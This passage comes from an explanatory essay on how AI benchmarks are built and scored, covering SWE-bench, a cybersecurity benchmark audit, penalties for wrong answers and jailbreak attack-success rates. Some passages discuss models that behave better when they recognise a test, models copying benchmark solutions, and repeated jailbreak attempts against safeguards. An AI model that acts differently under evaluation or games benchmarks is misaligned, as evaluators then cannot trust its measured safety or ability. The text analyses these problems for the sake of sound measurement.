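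OpenAI then adapted the benchmark for use under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, to measure how well models could do software engineering on their own. Faulty tasks would make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it was. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened a random sample of 1,699 tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault. One discarded task required a fix to produce a warning with exactly the right wording, although the issue didn't mention a warning.

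From the roughly 540 remaining tasks, OpenAI kept as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour, then drew the rest at random to reach 500. The new version, SWE-bench Verified, therefore combined a convenient source with targeted and random sampling. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33.2%. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase was not only due to easier tasks. Deployment risk influenced the dataset, but the tasks still came from the same 12 projects and their existing tests.

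Developers soon began reporting SWE-bench Verified scores routinely when they released new models. Brand and Denain (2025) examined the benchmark's tasks in an Epoch AI report, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* Nearly half came from a single project, the web framework Django, and five projects supplied over 80%. An experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour. Bug fixes made up 87% and feature requests 9%. With that mix, model A from the earlier example would beat model B. Brand and Denain attributed the tasks' small size to the selection rules, since a change that comes with a clear description and its own tests is usually small and self-contained.

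OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers re-examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). At least 16% of the benchmark was therefore faulty, compared with Brand and Denain's estimate of 5% to 10%. A model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones would score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Second, the tasks and their solutions were public, and models had seen some of them in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks.

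OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to abandon the benchmark, because Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own models, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks but takes them from software projects in much the same way. It withdrew that recommendation on July 8, 2026, a date given in Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped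 the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI traces the faults to the source material. Contributors write pull requests and tests to collaborate on a particular change, often after a long discussion that the model isn't given. Their tests check that change and may reject other correct solutions. Benchmark makers used this material twice because it made measurement easy, but it cost more than it seemed it would. To get 500 tasks for SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI paid for about 5,100 individual reviews, roughly ten for each task it kept, and many faults still got through.

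### Tests built from real work

Benchmark makers can instead ask people who do a job to write the tasks. For GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, experts in each field write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. Private tasks are less likely to end up in training data, and a human grader can accept a good solution that nobody foresaw. OpenAI describes this approach as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Wang and colleagues analyzed 220 GDPval tasks and found that they covered 47.8% of work domains and 58.5% of skills, the broadest coverage of any benchmark they studied. WebShop, an online shopping test with 12,251 tasks, covered 8.7% of domains and 12.2% of skills.

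Tasks taken from paid client work are realistic but not necessarily varied. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, covered only 8.7% of work domains. Nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects from several fields, covered 21.7%.

A company that runs a chatbot could draw a random sample from the requests it receives. A model's average score on that sample would estimate how well it handles the company's real traffic, at least until users' habits change. But real requests contain names, health problems and confidential documents. Publishing them would expose users and let other developers train on the test, while keeping them private would prevent outsiders from repeating the measurement. SWE-bench avoided the privacy problem by using requests that people had already posted in public, but this also meant that models could learn the answers.

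Medical benchmark makers face the same choice. Doctors can write fictional cases instead of using patients' records, which protects privacy, but their time is expensive and the mix of cases depends on what they consider typical. Medical benchmarks are already hard to reproduce. Only 104 of the 388 benchmarks in the *InclusionMed* survey came with enough material for outsiders to reproduce them directly. Another 80 had restricted or conditional access, and 93 had no public materials, though privacy is probably not the only reason.

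Human judgment is also harder to repeat than an automatic test. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 AI-written fixes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed human fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. After adjusting for this inconsistency in human review, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI fixes that had passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected fixes were only untidy, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't write acceptable fixes.

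METR's method costs less than building a whole benchmark from deployment. METR kept the public tasks and paid for expert review on 95 of the 500, enough to estimate how far the automatic score overstated the share of fixes that a project would accept. That correction may become outdated, however. METR found weak evidence that the approval rate was rising more slowly than the automatic score, by about 10 percentage points a year. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so applying the correction to current models would mean paying for new reviews.

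## Prompts, model settings and scoring rules

In their September 2026 audit, Berriche and colleagues measured how much the later stages of measurement, from the prompt to the marking rule, can change a score on a cybersecurity benchmark. They ran ten models on eight benchmarks, which together contain 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. Two models were proprietary (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four were general-purpose models with open weights, and four were specialised for security work. Many of the questions are multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Other tasks require a model to rate the severity of a software flaw or identify from a report which group carried out an attack.

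The researchers first looked for nine settings in each benchmark's documentation and compared them with the code its makers had released. Of the 72 settings, the documentation left 36 undefined and conflicted with the code on another 8, so anyone working from the documentation alone would have to guess 44 of them (61%). Neglect is a more likely explanation for such gaps than convention, because the field has no shared habits that would lead everyone to fill them in the same way. For example, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test how well models predict the severity of a flaw, but a lower score is better on CTI-Bench and a higher score is better on AthenaBench.

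Evaluators can test how a setting affects a score by marking old responses again (re-scoring) or by collecting new ones (re-generation). Suppose a model answered the earlier question about the Earth's atmosphere with "nitrogen" and no letter. Evaluators who kept that response can re-score it under a more lenient rule. Because the response stays the same, any change in the score comes entirely from the new rule. To learn what the model would have written under a different instruction, they have to run it again. Re-generation costs more and shows the effect of the instruction only through the new responses.

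### Breakdowns and typical effects

The largest effect from re-generation came from a stop sequence, which is text that ends a model's output as soon as the model produces it. The code for RedSage-Bench, the largest of the eight benchmarks, uses a line break. This suits a model that replies with a single letter, but Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers. It produced a line break before giving an answer, so it scored 0.0%. When the researchers let it finish and removed the reasoning before marking, it scored 85.9%.

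SecEval limits responses to five tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The service that the researchers used to run GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so it returned error messages for all 2,189 questions. SecEval's scoring program then searched these messages for the letters A to D. A few of the letters it found happened to match the right answers, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

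Scoring the same responses under different rules produced gaps of similar size. The RedSage-Bench code applies three marking rules to each response and doesn't specify which one counts. Primus-Merged, a small security model, scored 0.3% when its response had to match the recorded answer exactly and 80.0% when it only had to begin with that answer, because it often gave the right letter and then kept writing. In a CTI-Bench task with 1,000 questions, Gemma-4 gave only two answers that the program could read, and both were correct. The released code leaves unreadable answers out of the total, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. It would have scored 0.2% if they had counted as wrong.

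The typical effects are often much smaller. The table gives the largest and the median change for five choices, in percentage points.

| Choice | Largest effect | Median effect |
|---|---|---|
| Response must match the answer exactly, or only begin with it | 79.7 | 1.3 |
| Marking the written answer, or the option the model rates most probable | 40.9 | 2.8 |
| Default settings for randomness, or those in the documentation | 40.0 | 1.9 |
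| Three styles of prompt for the same task | 40 | 7 |
| Leaving out unreadable severity ratings, or counting them as the worst possible | 85.4 | 55.9 |

The figures above 80 points mostly reflect failures in which the scoring program never picked up the model's answer. A benchmark maker who looked at a few raw responses would probably notice them. Most choices of prompt, setting and scoring rule matter little for most models. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 90.7% on RedSage-Bench whether its responses had to match the correct answer exactly or only at the start. But small effects can decide which model comes first. On SecBench, another of the eight benchmarks, only two points separated the top three models under the researchers' own set-up. Scoring rules mattered much more for the severity ratings, where the rule for unreadable answers changed the typical affected model's score by more than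 half the scale.

### Rules that careful people could set differently

Berriche and colleagues identify four choices that they think can be defended in more than one way: how to find the answer in a response, whether unreadable answers count, whether a nearly correct answer earns partial credit, and whether to score the model's written answer or the probabilities it assigns to each option.

Partial credit affects scores most in the task of naming attackers. One CTI-Bench question describes a campaign by a group called SideCopy, and Llama-3.3 named Transparent Tribe, a related group. Strict marking counts this as wrong, but CTI-Bench also has a lenient rule that gives credit for it. On the task's 50 questions, Llama-3.3 scored 44% under strict marking and 70% under the lenient rule. Qwen3.6 had the largest difference between the two rules on identical responses, at 30 points. AthenaBench has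 a similar task with strict marking, on which Llama-3.3 scored 0%. The 70-point gap between that score and the model's lenient CTI-Bench score is the audit's largest for partial credit, but the two benchmarks also use different questions, so the marking rule explains only part of it.

Deployment risk could settle some of these disputes. The name of a related group may be nearly as useful as the right one to a security team that only wants to know what sort of attack to prepare for, but it is a wrong answer for a government about to accuse somebody in public. The use also affects how to score answers that software can't read. A company that feeds a model's responses straight into another program should count each of these as a failure, while an analyst reading the responses would understand most of them. The benchmark makers don't say which use they have in mind, but none of them treats following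 a format as part of the ability they want to measure, which favours reading the answers as a person would.

The researchers used GPT-5.4, one of the ten models under test, as the judge. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark nearly all the same responses from nine of the models, including GPT-5.4. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of the verdicts, and GPT-5.4 rated its own answers only 0.22 points higher than Sonnet rated them, so the choice of judge is unlikely to explain the main results.

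A correct marking rule still gives the wrong mark if the recorded answer is wrong. The researchers found 1,140 questions on which at least half the models agreed on an answer other than the recorded one. They used an automated search to check 998 of these against authoritative sources. The recorded answer was wrong in 238 cases (23.8%) and right in 653. For example, one question asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content, and the recorded answer is 60 instead of 52. The 23.8% applies only to questions that already looked suspicious, and the confirmed errors are about 0.5% of all 48,662 questions. The true share could be higher, because selecting questions this way misses wrong recorded answers that most of the models also gave.

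### Rankings under one standard set-up

Berriche and colleagues then ran all eight benchmarks with one standard set-up, as far as the tasks allowed, and kept the questions and recorded answers unchanged. All of the ten models except GPT-5.4 moved by at least three places in the ranking of at least one benchmark. Of the 80 positions (ten models on eight benchmarks), 35 changed by three places or more. Gemma-4 rose on every benchmark, by three to seven places, mainly because the original programs had failed to read its answers.

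On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer-security questions, the four specialised models fell by three to seven places. The correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. It was 0.03 for SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 for the other six benchmarks. A buyer who chose a specialised model because of such a ranking might have done better with a general one.

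Luck in the choice of questions doesn't explain these moves. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the same questions, every move of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. But they did not rerun the models, so the results leave out variation between runs. Neighbouring models were also often too close to separate. The new rankings depend on the researchers' answers to the four disputed questions, so they are not a true order by which to judge the old ones.

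The audit also examined whether the 23 tasks measure different abilities. In a principal component analysis, a method for finding patterns shared by the columns of a table, a single component explained 95.25% of the variance in the scores. The researchers interpret this component as a general scale from weaker to stronger models. If they are right, adding tasks makes a benchmark longer but not much more informative.

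This interpretation may be too strong. They describe a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and say that they standardised the columns. In such a table, one component would dominate if all the models scored low on the same tasks and high on the same others, even if the tasks ranked the models differently. The scores do have that pattern. No model got more than 9% on CTI-Bench's task of identifying attack techniques, while every model got at least 74% on RedSage-Bench's general questions under the standard set-up. The rankings from similar tasks also agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.29 for the two severity tasks and 0.24 for the two on naming attackers. Such weak agreement seems unlikely if one scale of model strength explained nearly everything.

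### The prompt that deployment risk calls for

A standard prompt makes models easier to compare, but users word their requests in different ways. To estimate ordinary reliability, evaluators would collect the wordings people use and weight the score for each by how common it is, as with kinds of task. Suppose 70% of users ask in a few plain words and get 60% correct answers, 25% add some context and get 70%, and 5% write careful instructions and get 90%. The weighted average is 64%, so a developer who publishes only the 90% is reporting a result that few users get.

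For a dangerous capability, the highest score testers can find matters more than the typical one, because somebody who wants help with a weapon can try different wordings and keep the one that works. Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to find the most a model can do. If testers stop too early, they will report that a model is safer than it is, and this mistake is worse when the model's hidden ability is greater. Testing can only establish a minimum for what a model can do, because there might always be a better prompt.

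The audit shows how far a careless prompt can understate a model's ability. The prompt for CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of ordinary security knowledge, shows the answer format with the letter X as a placeholder. Foundation-Sec, one of the specialised models, returned an empty response to 490 of the 500 questions and scored 1.0%, compared with 85.2% under the standard set-up. Primus-Merged scored 17.2% with the program's default settings, 57.2% with the randomness setting that the documentation specifies and 86.0% under the standard set-up. The 17.2% figure would be relevant to a company that planned to use the released prompt and code unchanged, but even 57.2% greatly understates what the model knows.

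A test for dangerous knowledge should be lenient about the format of answers, because a person with a harmful aim can read any of them. Evaluators should also decide whether to leave the provider's content filters on. Berriche and colleagues switched them off for the two proprietary models so that they wouldn't block security questions. This was reasonable for measuring knowledge, but the results don't show what an ordinary customer would receive.

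If testers try many prompts on the same questions and report the highest score, part of that score will be due to luck. They can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose the prompt and another to measure the score.

No prompt helps much if the model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model breaks a rule in 5% of the situations it treats as real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the test scenarios, the measured failure rate will be 1%, compared with 5% in use. Repeating the same test would make the 1% more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

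### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

If developers train or select models for high scores, the scoring rule can also affect how they behave. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models confidently state falsehoods instead of expressing uncertainty.

Suppose that a model's best answer has a probability p of being correct. Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score from answering is p, and the expected score from abstaining is 0. So guessing pays even if the model is only 1% sure. If a wrong answer instead costs λ points, the expected score from answering is

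p − λ(1 − p)

This is above 0 when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make a model answer only when it is more than t sure, the penalty has to be

λ = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) The threshold t is the same cost ratio used for the message filters, except that a wrong answer replaces a false alarm and a withheld correct answer replaces a missed case.

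Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one model abstains, while the other guesses and gets 10 right.

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong | 0 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 70 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 60 | −20 |

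The bold model scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a third of a point. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, reports a similar pattern in real models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

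One simple way to reduce errors is to have a model answer each question twice and abstain if its answers are inconsistent. When four leading models did this on SimpleQA, the number of wrong answers fell for every model, but so did accuracy, because the models also withheld some correct answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the improvement. This problem will persist as models learn more, because some questions are unanswerable, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out.

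Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025 marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. This scoring is appropriate if a wrong answer is no worse for the user than no answer, which can be true when answers are easy to check. For example, a programmer whose software tests catch every mistake may well prefer a model that always tries. But the nine benchmarks range from science questions to long reasoning puzzles, and a wrong answer is probably worse than no answer in at least some of them.

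If benchmark makers publish the numbers of correct, wrong and withheld answers, readers can apply any penalty for wrong answers and still compare accuracy with older results. This takes little extra work, although an evaluator who wants to tell models about the penalty has to run them again. Publishing accuracy alone therefore looks mostly like convention.

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a threshold in the prompt, and accept that the particular number may be "somewhat arbitrary or even random". They write that the ideal penalty might reflect harm, but that setting it this way is impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. Their reason for using the prompt is close to Jeffrey's: if the stakes are stated there, one model can adapt to all of them, and nobody has to agree on the right penalty.

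Some evaluators choose scoring rules with a particular use in mind. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial products that look up documents before answering. It sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 4 points because a company's knowledge-base assistant should answer only when its confidence is at least 80%. The prompts contain only the questions and don't mention the penalty, so the scores reflect how the products behave as sold.

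### Whether models follow a stated penalty

The proposal to state the penalty works only if models adjust to it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models at different stages of training. With the threshold at 75%, all 12 scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question. When Moon added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", average abstention rose from 20% to 91%.

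The models were reacting to the wording and not to the stakes. With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them abstain more often, but their abstention rate fell by 0.8 points. Moon also told the models how likely a given answer was to be correct and had them choose between giving it and abstaining. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it perfectly. So they failed to apply the rule even when they didn't have to judge their own confidence.

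Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that the four leading models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they too would have scored higher by never answering. Moon also cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models abstained at nearly the same rate across the range of penalties stated in the prompts.

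Evaluators can easily mistake the effect of offering the option to decline for the effect of the penalty. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested a 90% threshold on Claude models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6-Luna, and acknowledges that its instruction also draws attention to the option of declining. To separate the two effects, evaluators need to keep the instruction's wording the same and change only the number.

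Developers could have a separate program decide whether the model answers or abstains by comparing its confidence with the threshold. This guarantees that a higher threshold never produces more answers, but the confidence figures have to be well calibrated. When Moon adjusted them on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the program did worse at the 75% threshold than the simple instruction to answer or abstain. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead aims to train one model to follow any threshold. Earlier attempts had failed, and researchers blamed noisy training or models too small to learn every threshold at once.

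Anyone who averages scores over several thresholds also has to choose a scale. If the penalty at threshold t is t/(1 − t), a wrong answer loses 1 point at the 50% threshold and 99 points at 99%, so the strictest thresholds can dominate the average. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) avoids this by multiplying every score by 1 − t. A correct answer then earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and the expected score from answering is p − t, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. The two scales rank models in the same order at any single threshold, but may rank them differently when scores are averaged over many thresholds.

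### What an attack success rate counts

Safety testers who try to make a model break its rules usually report an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is usually the share of harmful requests on which the testers succeeded, although the name suggests the share of attempts, and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each request.

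Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Medical researchers would never compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients they had. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar comparison in a study of two methods for getting past a model's safeguards. The study reported success rates of 89% and 31% and concluded that the first method was more effective, but that method had 392 tries at each request and the other had one.

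If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

For a request with a success rate of 1% per try, this gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | about 10% |
| 50 | about 39% |
| 100 | about 63% |
| 392 | about 98% |

The same model, tested with the same method, can therefore look almost perfectly safe after one try and almost defenceless after 392.

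A one-try rate can't be converted into a many-try rate without knowing how the failures are spread over the requests. Suppose two models each average a one-try rate of 1% over 100 requests. The first fails 1% of the time on every request, while the second always fails on one request and never on the rest. After 392 tries per request, the rate is about 98% for the first model and still 1% for the second. When Chouldechova and colleagues tested an older open model under different settings, the one-try rate stayed near 20% under most of them, but the rate over 49 tries varied widely.

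The number of tries that matters for deployment risk depends on who is asking and what happens when they fail. The one-try rate is the best guide for an ordinary user who might come across harmful text by accident. Someone determined to get dangerous instructions can keep trying until the provider closes their account, so the relevant rate is the one for that many tries. If they could make 20, the chance of success in the example would be about 18%. Testers could publish the rate for every number of tries up to their maximum, much as researchers can publish robust accuracy over a range of limits. They would need to keep the result of each try, which many studies don't do.

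The choice of requests can make rates just as hard to interpret. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined used 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' policies. Models complied with between 31% and 52% of them on the first try, without any special method. But the requests include a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues also reviewed the ten requests on political activities and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly wouldn't in two, and was borderline in the other seven. A high success rate on such requests may show only that a model answers harmless questions.

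Graders make mistakes too, and equal accuracy on two systems doesn't make their rates comparable. The expected rate is

reported rate = (detection rate × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

The detection rate is the share of truly harmful responses that the grader counts as harmful, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it counts as harmful. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each of two systems' responses are truly harmful, and the grader classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The error rates below follow from their figures.

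| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Grader's detection rate | 76% | 90% |
| Grader's false alarm rate | 16% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably less safe, although the only difference is how the grader classifies its responses. In a similar real case, another research group noticed that two of its graders often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

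Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define exactly what they are measuring, check that answering each request really would be harmful, and report the grader's errors separately for each system and method. With those error rates, testers can work backwards to an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For system A this gives (46 − 16) / (76 − 16), or 50%. The correction requires people to check a sample of responses from every system, which is expensive. Testers who only want to know whether a failure is possible can skip it, since one confirmed example is enough. But it matters for any ranking, including AILuminate's relative grades. Those grades compare the chatbot under test with reference models, so a grader's errors cancel out only if they affect both in the same way.

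## When a shared convention is good enough

Grader errors, an odd prompt or an unusually hard set of questions won't distort a comparison between two systems if they affect both equally. A shared convention can therefore be useful even if nobody can justify the particular setting.

Fixed rules let a research group compare its result with another group's from years earlier without rerunning the older system. They also stop researchers from choosing the setting that gives their own system the best score. Suppose that five reasonable prompts give a model scores that vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 2 points. A team that tries all five and publishes the highest score gains about 2.3 points on average, which is often enough to take first place. Requiring everyone to use the standard prompt removes that advantage, even if the prompt is a poor one. Researchers also don't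 have to defend a shared convention again in each paper.

Speech recognition was one of the first fields to work this way. In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) recount that researchers objected when their funder wanted to test them twice a year. Once they had a common test they could run themselves, they ran it every hour.

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes the fullest case for benchmarks in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* and in a book of the same title, published in October 2026. The essay argues that benchmarks worked despite the usual complaints about them, including narrow goals, overfitting, social bias and the exploitation of the workers who label the data. Hardt accepts these complaints, writing that "all of this is true." Statisticians advised locking the test set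 away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed on them for years. ImageNet still guided steady improvements in image classifiers for nearly a decade. Hardt explains that model rankings tend to hold up on new datasets, although scores do not. He calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

### Ranking, trend and verdict

People use scores to rank systems, to track a trend, and to judge whether a level of performance is acceptable. A simple model shows why an arbitrary setting can serve the first two purposes and fail the third. Suppose that changing the setting changes every system's score according to the same straight line:

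new score = a × old score + b, with a greater than 0

If changing the setting turns every score x into ax + b, with a greater than zero, the gap between two systems is multiplied by a and b cancels out, so their order stays the same. If progress halved from one year to the next under the old setting, it also halved under the new one. But whether a new score reaches a pass mark depends on both a and b, which nobody knows without running the test under the new setting.

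Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test and estimated such a line, with a = 1.11 and b = −20.2 percentage points (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). The table applies their line to three imaginary classifiers released a year apart.

| Classifier | Original test | Rebuilt test |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| Year 2 | 75.0% | about 63.1% |
| Year 3 | 80.0% | 68.6% |

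Both tests rank the classifiers in the same order and show steady progress, of 5 points a year on one and about 5.5 on the other. With a pass mark of 70%, all three pass the original test but none pass the rebuilt one. Similarly, METR's 50% and 80% time horizons differ greatly in length but double at about the same rate.

### The rebuilt image tests

Recht and colleagues built new tests for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original instructions as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to do the same selection task. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test and 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test, but their ranking hardly changed. The model that led on the original ImageNet test came third on the new one, level with the new leader at 72.2%.

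Each point of improvement on the original tests came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If overfitting from years of tuning on the same test images explained the lower scores, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, but they couldn't rule out that years of reuse had inflated every model's score on the original tests by about the same amount.

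A small change in how photographs were selected made the images harder to classify. The researchers built three versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs and checked the labels by hand. The versions differed in how many workers had to agree that a photograph showed, say, a particular breed of dog.

| How the researchers chose photographs | Average share of workers who agreed | Average change in accuracy |
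|---|---|---|
| To match the original test's agreement rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers agreed | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

The spread of about 14 points roughly equals the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks tested. Any of these rules would have been a reasonable convention, but the same accuracy threshold would have meant something different under each.

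Recht and colleagues suggest a model of how scores can move so much without the order changing. Each classifier has a single level of skill, s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance of a correct label rises with skill and falls with difficulty. Averaged over the test, this gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. Harder images raise μ and lower everyone's accuracy, but the more skilled classifier stays ahead whatever μ and σ are. The model also suggests when rankings should break down. If one classifier is better at dogs and another at trucks, no single s describes either of them, and the order depends on the mix of images, as it did with bug fixes and new features.

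Rankings of image classifiers also held under a much bigger change. Hardt describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch and got the same ranking. The ranking may have held only because they trained every design on the same data. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) cites research in which rankings were stable only under that condition. But companies train their language models on different data, and much of it is secret.

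### Language models change places more often

Researchers usually measure the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share of pairs in the opposite order)

Without ties, a τ of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs keep their order, and a τ of 0.5 means that 75% do.

Changing only the wording of questions gives a result much like the one for ImageNet. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to reword each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks five ways, then tested 34 models. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the reworded questions and only one did better, yet the models' order changed little, with τ above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. However, these models were easy to keep in order because their average accuracy ranged widely, from 87% down to 24%, which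 is no better than guessing among four answers.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) also found that replacing words barely changed the ranking of models on MMLU (τ = 0.98). Rankings changed more on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, where GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th place after word changes and GPT-OSS-120B rose from 14th to 9th after changes to sentence structure.

Rankings agree much less across different benchmarks. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found an average τ of 0.52. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a τ of 0.55. The cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues also found that pairs of tasks on the same subject ranked the models differently.

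Unequal preparation explains a large part of this. Developers increasingly train models on material that resembles popular tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that this can make one family of models look better than another, though they don't regard it as malpractice. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave every model the same extra training on each benchmark's practice examples before testing the model on that benchmark. The average τ rose to 0.76 overall and 0.84 on mathematics, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. They used only models with up to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement in agreement between two mathematics tests without using any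 practice examples.

Giving every model the same extra training before testing also changes what the ranking measures. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026) explains that ordinary scores show which model works best immediately, while scores after extra training show which one adapts best. A company that plans to use a chatbot as sold needs the ordinary scores, on which the benchmarks disagree. The extra training also takes a lot of computation, since the study needed 1,464 separately trained models.

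Combining many tasks into one ranking can make the ranking less stable. Hardt points out that adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, while model B comes second on the first two and first on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 against 1.67. Two new models then finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks, but between them on the third. A drops to fourth on that task, which raises its average to 2.0 and puts B in the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this, but gives more influence to tasks on which scores vary widely.

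The choice of tasks also affects rankings. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) re-ranked 55 models using different combinations of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, and as many as six different models could come first.

### Aiming at the leaderboard

Once a convention is popular, developers have a reason to aim at it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated this on Chatbot Arena, then the best-known public ranking of chatbots. Visitors type in a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site's operator, LMArena, converts the votes into scores so that

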